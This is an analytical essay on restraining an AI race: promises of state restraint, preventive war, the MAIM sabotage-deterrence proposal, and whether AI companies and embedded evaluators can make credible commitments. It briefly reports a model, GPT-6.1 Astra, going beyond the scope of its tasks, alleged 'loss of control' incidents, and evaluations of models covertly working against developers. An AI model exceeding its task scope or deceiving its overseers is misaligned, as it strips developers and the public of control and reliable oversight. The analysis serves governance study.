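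Patell and Guest argue that a government's promise of restraint matters even though companies build the leading models, because the government could buy the capabilities it wants and rivals may assume it has close links to the companies whether or not it does. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman performance at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

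Two problems make restraint hard to prove. One is what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A penalty that matters to a state today may not matter once that state has become far more powerful. For example, losing $100 billion would hurt less if AI had made the economy ten times larger. The other is the type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. Voters may choose a new president, or the current one may grow more ambitious once domination is within reach.

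A short formula shows how much the type-shift problem matters. Let p be the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive, V the rival's loss if that happens, and c the rival's cost of preventive war. The rival holds back only if pV is no greater than c, or

p ≤ c/V

If domination would be ten times as bad for a rival as a preventive war, the rival will attack when it puts the risk of domination above 10 per cent. A country that elects a president every four years will struggle to keep its rivals' estimates below that level.

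Political scientists distinguish four ways a state can show that it means what it says by accepting a loss, or the risk of one. It can tie its hands, for example by making a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break. In Patell and Guest's model, this works only if the penalty for breaking the pledge is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain by domination. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to.

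A government can also accept sunk costs, which it bears now whatever it does later. These costs can't separate a restrained government from an aggressive one, because the aggressive one gains even more from avoiding a preventive war and so will accept them too. Sunk costs high enough to deter the aggressive government would also deter the restrained one. Instalment costs come later but also don't depend on how the government behaves, so they fail for the same reason.

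Reducible costs, which a government incurs at the start and recovers only if it behaves well, are more promising. The United States might, for example, keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. They could stay abroad indefinitely while Americans used them, so no one would have to decide when to return the deposit. But the deposit would have to be enormous to outweigh the gains from domination, and a dominant United States might take the chips back by force. To prevent their destruction, though, it would have to attack the rival and the host at the same time, which is harder than attacking only the rival.

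The most ambitious idea is a foreclosure guarantee, which would make domination impossible or extremely difficult even for a government that wanted it. Developers might build AI systems that lack the dangerous abilities or that refuse to use them even when ordered to. If rivals could confirm this, they would have little reason to fear domination. At present, developers can't make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also need to know that there were no hidden models. A permitted research model might also invent a weapon that worked without further help from AI, or help build a successor without the same limits.

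Patell and Guest describe a related idea, the "active shield", a weapon that can fire only in response to an attack. A simpler version would switch itself off when it entered a rival's airspace. This version would be harder to fool, because a weapon can detect its location more easily than it can determine who started a war. Rivals would still need to check that most of the American arsenal had these limits.

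Governments could adopt weaker measures sooner. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could stop officials from withholding details of secret AI weapons programmes from most of the relevant members of Congress. Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike. Patell and Guest warn that the wording of such a requirement would matter. One earlier bill covered only combat that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces, but an automated attack might use no soldiers and be over in an hour.

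These measures differ in who restrains the leading state. If only that state enforces its promise, everyone else depends on its goodwill. Stronger powers for Congress restrain the government from within, as a republic is supposed to, while chips held abroad give outsiders some power of their own. The last two come closer to what Deudney calls negarchy, but neither makes restraint mutual unless the rival offers something similar.

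Patell and Guest think restraint is most likely to work when rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that decisive strategic advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then use it for domination. The overall risk of domination is 15 per cent. If modest measures reduce the chance that the United States would misuse its advantage in this way to 30 per cent, the overall risk falls to 9 per cent, below the 10 per cent at which the rival in the earlier example attacks. If the rival is instead 95 per cent sure that the advantage is possible and 95 per cent sure that the United States would then get it, the United States would have to reduce the chance of misuse to about 11 per cent, which would take much stronger guarantees.

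Rivals may also expect to catch up, in which case the restraints need to last only until they do. So modest measures are worth trying now, while nobody knows whether decisive advantage is possible. Relying on these measures would be a mistake once a rival is convinced that one is possible.

### Is the race worth winning?

Those who want the United States to race to build superintelligence assume that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions hold, the race itself is extremely dangerous.

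China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack data centres or chip factories with conventional weapons or cyberattacks, hoping that the war would stay limited. The United States could avoid this risk if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. But the argument for racing assumes that states do understand the stakes, and a project this large would be hard to hide. And if rivals have a good chance of winning, racing could well end in the outcome it was meant to prevent.

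If the United States avoided a war, it could still lose control of the system. A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it, and a race leaves less time to make it safe. Even if the United States kept control, the few people directing the system would have unprecedented power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think is probably incompatible with democratic checks. A state with an 80 per cent chance of getting past each of these three dangers would have only about a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three.

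Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose joint restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. But if racing alone is worth 4, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

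So their conclusion depends on how much a leader values winning alone. They give good reasons to value it less than many advocates do, but a confident government may think it can manage all three dangers. They also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. That seems reasonable for a secret government programme, but less so for companies that train their best models in the data centres they use to serve customers.

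The risk of preventive war is also disputed. Patell and Guest place *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette and three co-authors, at the low end of the range of opinion. The sabotage proposal, MAIM, is at the high end.

Powell's reasoning offers some support for the lower estimate. If war costs each side 0.4 per period in the earlier example, war now is worth only 1.0 to the declining state. The rival can match that by letting the declining state have today's prize, even if the rival's chance of winning is about to rise to 90 per cent. A nuclear war would cost much more than the prize in most disputes. The greater danger comes from leaders who think they can keep an attack small. Iran's bombing of Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 shows that data centres are already targets, although Iran was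 in a conflict with the United States at the time and was not trying to stop an AI project.

History also suggests that leaders are reluctant to start preventive wars against other major powers. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and could expect to lose that position, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep it. This is only one case, and a monopoly on a few bombs was far from a decisive strategic advantage.

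Burdette and Demelash's working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war. The newsletter Import AI concludes from this research that AI makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for anyone advising governments, because a warning that AI could decide the balance of power might persuade leaders either to negotiate or to attack.

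Mueller sorts the ways of preventing such an attack into three groups: making it unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and reassuring or rewarding the rival. Mazarr (2026), in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, say that the United States should put avoiding disaster ahead of winning. They want it to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever its rivals develop, without limiting the pace of progress. Resilience eases the commitment problem because a state that can survive being behind has less reason to attack.

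A leading state therefore has reasons to accept some restraint, such as fear of an attack, an accident or its own government. A short lead is another reason, since a state that may be behind in a year would want rules that protect it then. These reasons favour modest limits, such as declaring large training runs, more than limits that would give up the lead. An American offer to give up the lead in AI could easily fail, as the Baruch Plan did, if rivals thought its terms would preserve American dominance.

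### States without frontier AI

Most states have no frontier models, and no nuclear deterrent unless an ally protects them. They also can't launch a preventive attack with much hope of success, so a leading state that worries only about preventive war has little reason to reassure them.

An agreement between the United States and China could still make a war or a dangerous accident less likely. But it would limit what the two states did to each other, not necessarily what either did to anyone else. In Deudney's terms, they would have a negarchy between them but could still form a hierarchy over everyone else.

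Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would set common standards, such as distinct hardware for military AI, so that observers could tell military from civilian systems. Governments could encourage companies to join by paying more for compliant products and excluding noncompliant ones from valuable markets. Forming a cartel would be quicker than negotiating a universal treaty, but countries outside it would have to accept standards they had no part in writing.

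Enforcement could make the inequality more obvious. Brundage, who favours shared standards for safety and security, suggests tariffs, financial restrictions, visa bans and even full trade embargoes against states or companies that break them. In extreme cases, he would have a coalition threaten security action. He also wants rewards, including early access to the commercial benefits of AI. A government might accept penalties for breaking rules that also bind the coalition's strongest members, but it would have much less reason to accept rules that those members could rewrite whenever it suited them.

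The Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed five states to keep nuclear weapons while the other members renounced them and accepted inspections. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members were promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every state joined, but India refused, calling the treaty discriminatory, and later built its own arsenal.

States without frontier AI have some bargaining power. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea provide parts of the chip supply chain that both leaders would find hard to replace. Patell and Guest suggest that a leader might place chips abroad as a guarantee, and other countries could host them. A host with the legal right and practical ability to switch those chips off would have a small but real check on a much stronger state, and could ask for protection in return.

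## Can threats of sabotage replace agreed restraint?

A leading state that refuses to agree to limits might still hold back if its rivals could wreck what it was building. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, develop this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the plan for deterrence by sabotage that Arnold criticised. It is meant to deter any state from trying to become the sole owner of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

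### How the threat would work

Suppose one state is about to build superintelligence alone. If it keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone is in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. A state that foresees this sabotage has less reason to attempt the project.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, they distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They fear that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an insurmountable one.

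Rivals would respond in stages, which would give the other side chances to back down. They would start with spying and covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then move to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja think threats of sabotage are realistic because frontier AI is easy to damage. Its data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

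The threat works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, so the proposal asks states not to harden them against attack. States would also build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and tell each other which projects they would not tolerate. More cooperative versions add inspections and a joint off-switch. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the standoff would last some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify better.

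### Prevention instead of retaliation

*Superintelligence Strategy* compares MAIM to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But the two work differently at almost every step.

| Step | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat forbids | Launching an attack | Pursuing sole control of superintelligence |
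| What the other side has to notice | Missiles in flight | Research progress inside a rival's laboratories |
| When the other side acts | After the attack begins | Before the project succeeds |
| What has to survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The rival's vulnerability to sabotage |
| What happens if a government waits to be sure | It can still retaliate, from submarines for example | The rival may finish the project |

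The last row matters most because a government with nuclear-armed submarines at sea can wait to find out whether an alarm is false, while MAIM rewards a government for acting early on poor information. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that this reverses the logic of the nuclear peace, which lasted because neither side could gain by striking first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption and say the nuclear parallel was only a teaching aid. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This comparison does not help their case, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States could each retaliate against the other. The United States also kept its own nuclear weapons, and in Deudney's terms, one state preventing another from acquiring what it already has is closer to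 hierarchy than to mutual restraint.

### Balance of power or negarchy?

Applying Deudney's definitions to MAIM is an inference, but they fit fairly well. Rivals would restrain each other without a ruler above them, which is part of what he means by negarchy. But the basic version of MAIM has no agreed rules, common body or settled limits. Each government decides for itself what its rival may build, whether the rival has built it, and how much force to use in response. This is closer to a balance of power under anarchy, in which states act against whichever of them is growing too strong.

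The vulnerability of data centres is at first a material restraint. If AI projects become easier to hide or protect, that vulnerability will last only if governments choose to preserve it. The superpowers made a similar choice in 1972, when they limited missile defences by treaty so that each remained exposed to the other's retaliation. The treaty set numerical limits and gave a joint commission the job of handling disputes. A version of MAIM with inspections and a joint off-switch would also move toward agreed restraint, so the term covers arrangements from a bare balance of power to something close to negarchy.

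### Unclear red lines

*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, tests the proposal against seven conditions for deterrence. The biggest problem it finds is the red line, the point at which a rival would attack. Companies are likely to automate their research gradually, so no single step may seem to justify an attack. A model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Even developers can't fully foresee how much a model will improve after training, so a foreign government has little chance of tracking those improvements.

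MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. States are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when a rival has crossed the threshold for sabotage. They could threaten targets that are easier to identify, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence doesn't need a precise one. American generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has brought down the American power grid with one. Governments could also explain their limits in continuing talks, and early, mild sabotage would show a rival that it had gone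 too far.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threat can deter. But the share of a laboratory's research that AI does is not obvious to everyone, as a power cut is. If governments are unsure both where the limit is and what the other side is doing, they can easily misread each other. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. That may be true when the deterrent is a general fear of losing a project, but mild sabotage can't serve as a message if its victim doesn't know who did it or mistakes it for a technical fault.

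Proponents of MAIM say that, in most projections, a recursion in which AI systems build better AI systems would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to respond. MIRI thinks it could happen too fast for rivals to identify and stop. Nobody has observed such a recursion, so the security of a government relying on MAIM would depend on a forecast.

In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the political scientist Erica Lonergan (2025) argues more generally that states will find it harder to deter the development of superintelligence than to deter particular military uses of AI. A government can hardly make a clear threat against a capability it can't yet describe, and a rival that expects an enormous advantage may accept almost any loss to get it.

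### Would sabotage stop a project?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that an attack would set a rival back for long. The victim could rebuild its data centres, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. MIRI adds that developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI admits that these exercises are a limited sample.

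A delay can be enough, though, if it is as long as the leader's advantage. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a six-month delay to only the American projects would have closed the gap. If each side delayed the other by six months, the gap would stay the same. Sabotage by both sides therefore gives more time for safety research or negotiation, but doesn't necessarily preserve the balance of power.

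In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that either country could carry out the threat. They thought an attacker might need to hit hundreds of AI-related sites, which neither country could do in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They also doubted that the threat would deter anyone. A state that abandons its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage.

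Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats under MAIM would target especially dangerous methods, which would push a determined rival towards safer ones. This reply depends on how much the rival must give up. Let P be the value of a state's ordinary AI programme, G the extra gain from dominance, and s the chance that a bid for dominance survives sabotage. Assume that a state loses its whole programme if its bid fails.

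If rivals demand that the state give up the whole programme, obeying leaves it with nothing, while continuing is worth s(P + G). Continuing is then better however small s is, which is the RAND objection. If rivals demand only that it avoid a recursion, obeying is worth P, and a bid for dominance pays only when

s > P/(P + G)

If dominance would be worth nine times the ordinary programme, the state holds back only if it thinks sabotage would succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. A narrow demand therefore answers the RAND objection in principle, but the sabotage still has to be very reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that an aggressive state would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would help deter it. But MIRI's doubts about sabotage suggest that 90 per cent would be difficult to reach. If sabotage isn't reliable enough, the state threatening it has to threaten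 wider punishment, which raises the risk of war.

A state threatened with sabotage can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja have no good answer to this. They cite American warnings as proof that vague threats work, but those warnings could also deter an attack on American data centres.

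*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a later essay by Delaney, estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development by at least six months. Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will attack effectively, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance of the delay. The three probabilities are personal judgements. Lowering each by ten points gives 15 per cent, and raising each by ten gives 39 per cent. Across that range, the chance of a delay is too high for governments to ignore, but they could not rely on it.

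### Does MAIM create the danger or manage it?

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from racing to build superintelligence. Arnold objects in AI Frontiers that rivals can't see each other's progress clearly, but that problem would exist without MAIM, and so would the risk of preventive war. If states will consider sabotage anyway, an agreed way of escalating should be safer than improvising in a crisis.

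This is a good answer if leaders already expect a sudden and decisive breakthrough. Mazarr thinks neither the American nor the Chinese government expects one. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, without a single moment that gives one country control over everyone else. If he is right, a doctrine of sabotage could lead governments to fear a moment that never comes. He and his RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studies the other's research for signs of danger.

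Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the real coercion and that sabotage is self-defence. Republican theory partly supports both sides. A successful bid for dominance would create a hierarchy, but letting every government attack on its own suspicion leaves states in anarchy.

### From threats to an agreement

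Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as "scaffolding" for enforceable agreements. Governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect cheating and stop it, and they won't rush to build verification systems without a strong reason. Fear of sabotage might give them one. The nuclear precedent gives this some support, because the superpowers were vulnerable to each other before they reached agreements.

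The Cold War superpowers could let each other count their missiles because each would still have enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a rival may learn from an inspection what to sabotage, so governments have a reason to hide their projects. Lonergan, drawing on the strategist Thomas Schelling, notes that a state making a deterrent threat must also reassure its rival that it won't be harmed if it complies. Basic MAIM offers little reassurance, because the state making the threat may be racing to build the same technology.

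Delaney expects the United States to escalate if China sabotages American projects while continuing its own, and to be more open to a deal if China also slows down. A threat of sabotage is therefore more likely to lead to an agreement if the state making it accepts the limit it demands of its rival, which would turn coercion into mutual restraint.

MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at advanced chip production or the concentration of computing power needed for frontier AI. Such a line would also hold back some useful AI, but governments could monitor chips and computing power much more easily than automated research. If they agreed on the limit and the inspections first, sabotage could be a last resort against a violation that both sides had defined. Sabotage would still be dangerous, but it would enforce a shared rule, which a government acting on suspicion alone can't do.

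Delaney lists stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would favour MAIM, because rivals could then see into each other's projects and disrupt them. But weaker security could let criminals or other states steal the models. *Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes keeping dangerous AI from spreading to such groups, which conflicts with its reliance on threats of sabotage.

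Mazarr wants the United States and China to formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants the United States to make its own systems harder to destroy, partly by hiding and dispersing them. Frelinger and Mueller also favour resilience. However, hiding and dispersing data centres would make limits on training much harder to verify.

Well-protected data centres could stay visible, like Cold War missile silos, and inspectors could visit them. Hendrycks and Khoja would object that this protection rules out sabotage, the quickest way to stop a government that cheats. Other governments would have to rely on slower penalties, such as cutting off its supply of chips. If a recursion takes years, those penalties might work, and protected, visible sites look safer than a standing threat of sabotage. If it takes weeks, the penalties would come too late, but a government relying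 on sabotage would also have very little time to recognise the danger and act.

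## Can frontier AI companies be parties to mutual restraint?

If the United States and China agreed to restrain AI development, neither government could carry out the agreement alone, because companies train the leading models. An American promise about training would hold only if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google obeyed it. The companies could also make promises of their own, to each other or to a foreign government. In September 2026, several of their chief executives called for slower development, so it matters whether a company can be a party to mutual restraint.

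### A test of quasi-sovereignty

Deudney's restraints bind political communities, and a company isn't one. But some bodies that aren't states have been quasi-sovereign, meaning that they held powers usually reserved to states. The following test of whether an AI company is quasi-sovereign is an inference from republican theory, not Deudney's own proposal.

- **Control of dangerous capability:** the company decides what happens to something that others have reason to fear.
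- **Power to make and keep commitments:** it can bind its future managers and owners as well as its present ones.
- **Recognition by states:** governments deal with it as a party whose consent they need.
- **Independence from a host government:** the government where it is based can't simply order it to break its word.
- **Accountability to a public:** the people whom its choices endanger can punish or remove those who run it.

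A company with no accountability could still keep a bargain. But it would then be one more power that nobody restrains.

### Companies that made war and peace

Private companies have passed most of this test before. Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman's *Outsourcing Empire* (2020) describes "company-states", trading companies whose charters let them raise armies, make treaties and govern territory. The Mughal emperor granted the most powerful of these, the English East India Company, the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, and by the early nineteenth century it had an army of some 200,000 men.

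Company-states could also agree to restrain each other. The English and French companies spent years fighting in southern India on behalf of rival princes. At the end of 1754 their governors arranged a truce and a provisional treaty, under which both companies would stay out of the princes' quarrels. But Britain and France went to war in 1756, and the companies were soon fighting again. They had the soldiers and authority to make peace, but they weren't independent enough of their home governments to keep it.

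Phillips and Sharman attribute the rise of these companies largely to the weakness of European rulers, who wanted power overseas but couldn't afford to project it themselves. The companies declined as states grew stronger and people came to see war and government as public business. The East India Company did worst on accountability. Millions of people died in the Bengal famine of 1770 while the company was collecting taxes there, and the people of Bengal had no means of removing it. Parliament in London gradually brought the company under supervision, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858.

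AI companies resemble company-states in that governments rely on their capital and skill for something they consider strategic. But AI companies have no soldiers or territory, and they are much easier for a government to reach. A letter from London could take six months to arrive in Calcutta, so the East India Company's officers often acted first and explained later. The American government can send a court order to OpenAI's head office in San Francisco the same day.

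### Power without independence

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies exercise a form of sovereignty over the digital world. He pointed out, for example, that Facebook and Twitter suspended President Trump's accounts after the US Capitol riot in January 2021 without any government telling them to. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argued that AI governance would have to include the companies as well as governments. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had an interest in that conclusion.

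Stephen Walt, a realist at Harvard, disagreed with Bremmer in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). He argued that states can still tax, regulate and coerce technology companies, which have no armies.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department over how the armed forces could use Anthropic's models offers some support to both sides. The biographer Sebastian Mallaby discussed it with the law professor Jack Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety*. The Trump administration declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label that Mallaby thinks no American company had received before. In a message to staff that later leaked, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he wouldn't give the administration the obedience it wanted. Anthropic then developed Mythos, whose hacking ability alarmed officials, and Amodei soon went to the White House to discuss it.

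Anthropic defied the defence department and the White House then sought its cooperation, which could hardly have happened with an ordinary supplier. But the government could punish Anthropic, which had no way to punish it in return. Mallaby adds that the Treasury Secretary reportedly raised the idea of requisitioning the technology or taking some other power over it. Mallaby broadly agrees with Goldsmith that the American government will end up controlling frontier AI, through regulation if not ownership. The companies also want the government's business. Patell and Guest note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won military awards worth up to $200 million.

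The companies do better on control of dangerous capability, because they hold the models' weights and decide what to train. But their control is weaker than it looks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". These are allegations, but OpenAI can't fully guarantee a promise about its agents if it can't be sure what they will do.

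Governments recognise that they need to talk to the companies, but this falls short of recognising them as parties. The companies that signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 were all American, so the accord was closer to an industry's promises to its own government than to a treaty.

### What the companies promised

AI companies had a mixed record of keeping commitments before the promises of autumn 2026. According to Mallaby, when Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the conditions of the sale ruled out military uses of its AI and required an ethics committee separate from Google's management. Google did not honor the committee requirement. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis campaigned privately but unsuccessfully for an independent board from 2016 to 2019. Google now provides AI to the national security establishment.

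Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve, included a unilateral pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pausing alone puts a company at the greatest disadvantage when rivals are close behind, which is when Anthropic no longer wanted to be bound by its pledge.

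OpenAI did stop some work that year without a matching promise from anyone. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) and work on its next Astra model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. It later decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had gone beyond the scope of its tasks. These decisions show that a company can give up time and sales for safety. But OpenAI alone decided when to stop and what would justify restarting, so nobody else could rely on it to stop next time.

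On 12 September, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that companies first admit outside evaluators and then coordinate the pace of development, and that governments eventually cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not other companies did. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI) and Hassabis endorsed versions of the proposal (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

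On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to use independent auditors or evaluators. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among the opponents of a slowdown. Both could support the accord because it includes no commitment to slow down.

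### Were the evaluators embedded?

Anthropic largely kept its promise. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving employee-like access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that six researchers received company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encouraged staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports.

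Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station inspectors permanently in the largest banks, but the arrangement is weaker. Bank inspectors work for an authority that can order a bank to change its practices, while METR can only publish its findings. Anthropic can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't opt out of supervision.

OpenAI announced its own programme, with narrower terms, on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists many of those terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the evaluators' own accounts.

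| Evaluator and company | What the evaluator studies | How far the company controls the work |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
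| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers; six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to and may redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour; six weeks | OpenAI approves the models, documents and researchers in advance |
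| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

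Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI may well have met its obligations under the White House accord but hasn't kept Altman's September promise. That seems fair. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, though the magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI. It objects that OpenAI can set different terms for each evaluator and has the final say on much of what they investigate.

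Apollo partly made up for these limits by negotiating the right to say publicly what it couldn't examine and how the redactions affect its conclusions. Readers can then at least tell whether Apollo found no problems or was unable to check.

Employees may still be afraid to speak. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe that OpenAI dismissed them because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk. If so, evaluators who depend on conversations with staff will learn less.

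Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another weakness. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator and pays it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

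None of these arrangements is mutual yet, because each company has opened itself to outsiders but not to its rivals. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came closer. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the company used them. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, and the companies approved what METR could make public. A single evaluator working inside all the companies could tell each one whether the others were keeping a limit, without revealing their secrets.

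### Who decides when a limit applies?

Many company pledges take effect only when a threshold is crossed, and the company usually judges whether that has happened. Anthropic's policy, for example, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that this threshold has two conditions. The first is that Anthropic's models are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The second is that AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

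METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and attributes most of the acceleration to AI. The earlier period may not be exactly the baseline that Anthropic's policy requires. Even if it is, a threshold of two lies well inside the interval, so the data alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

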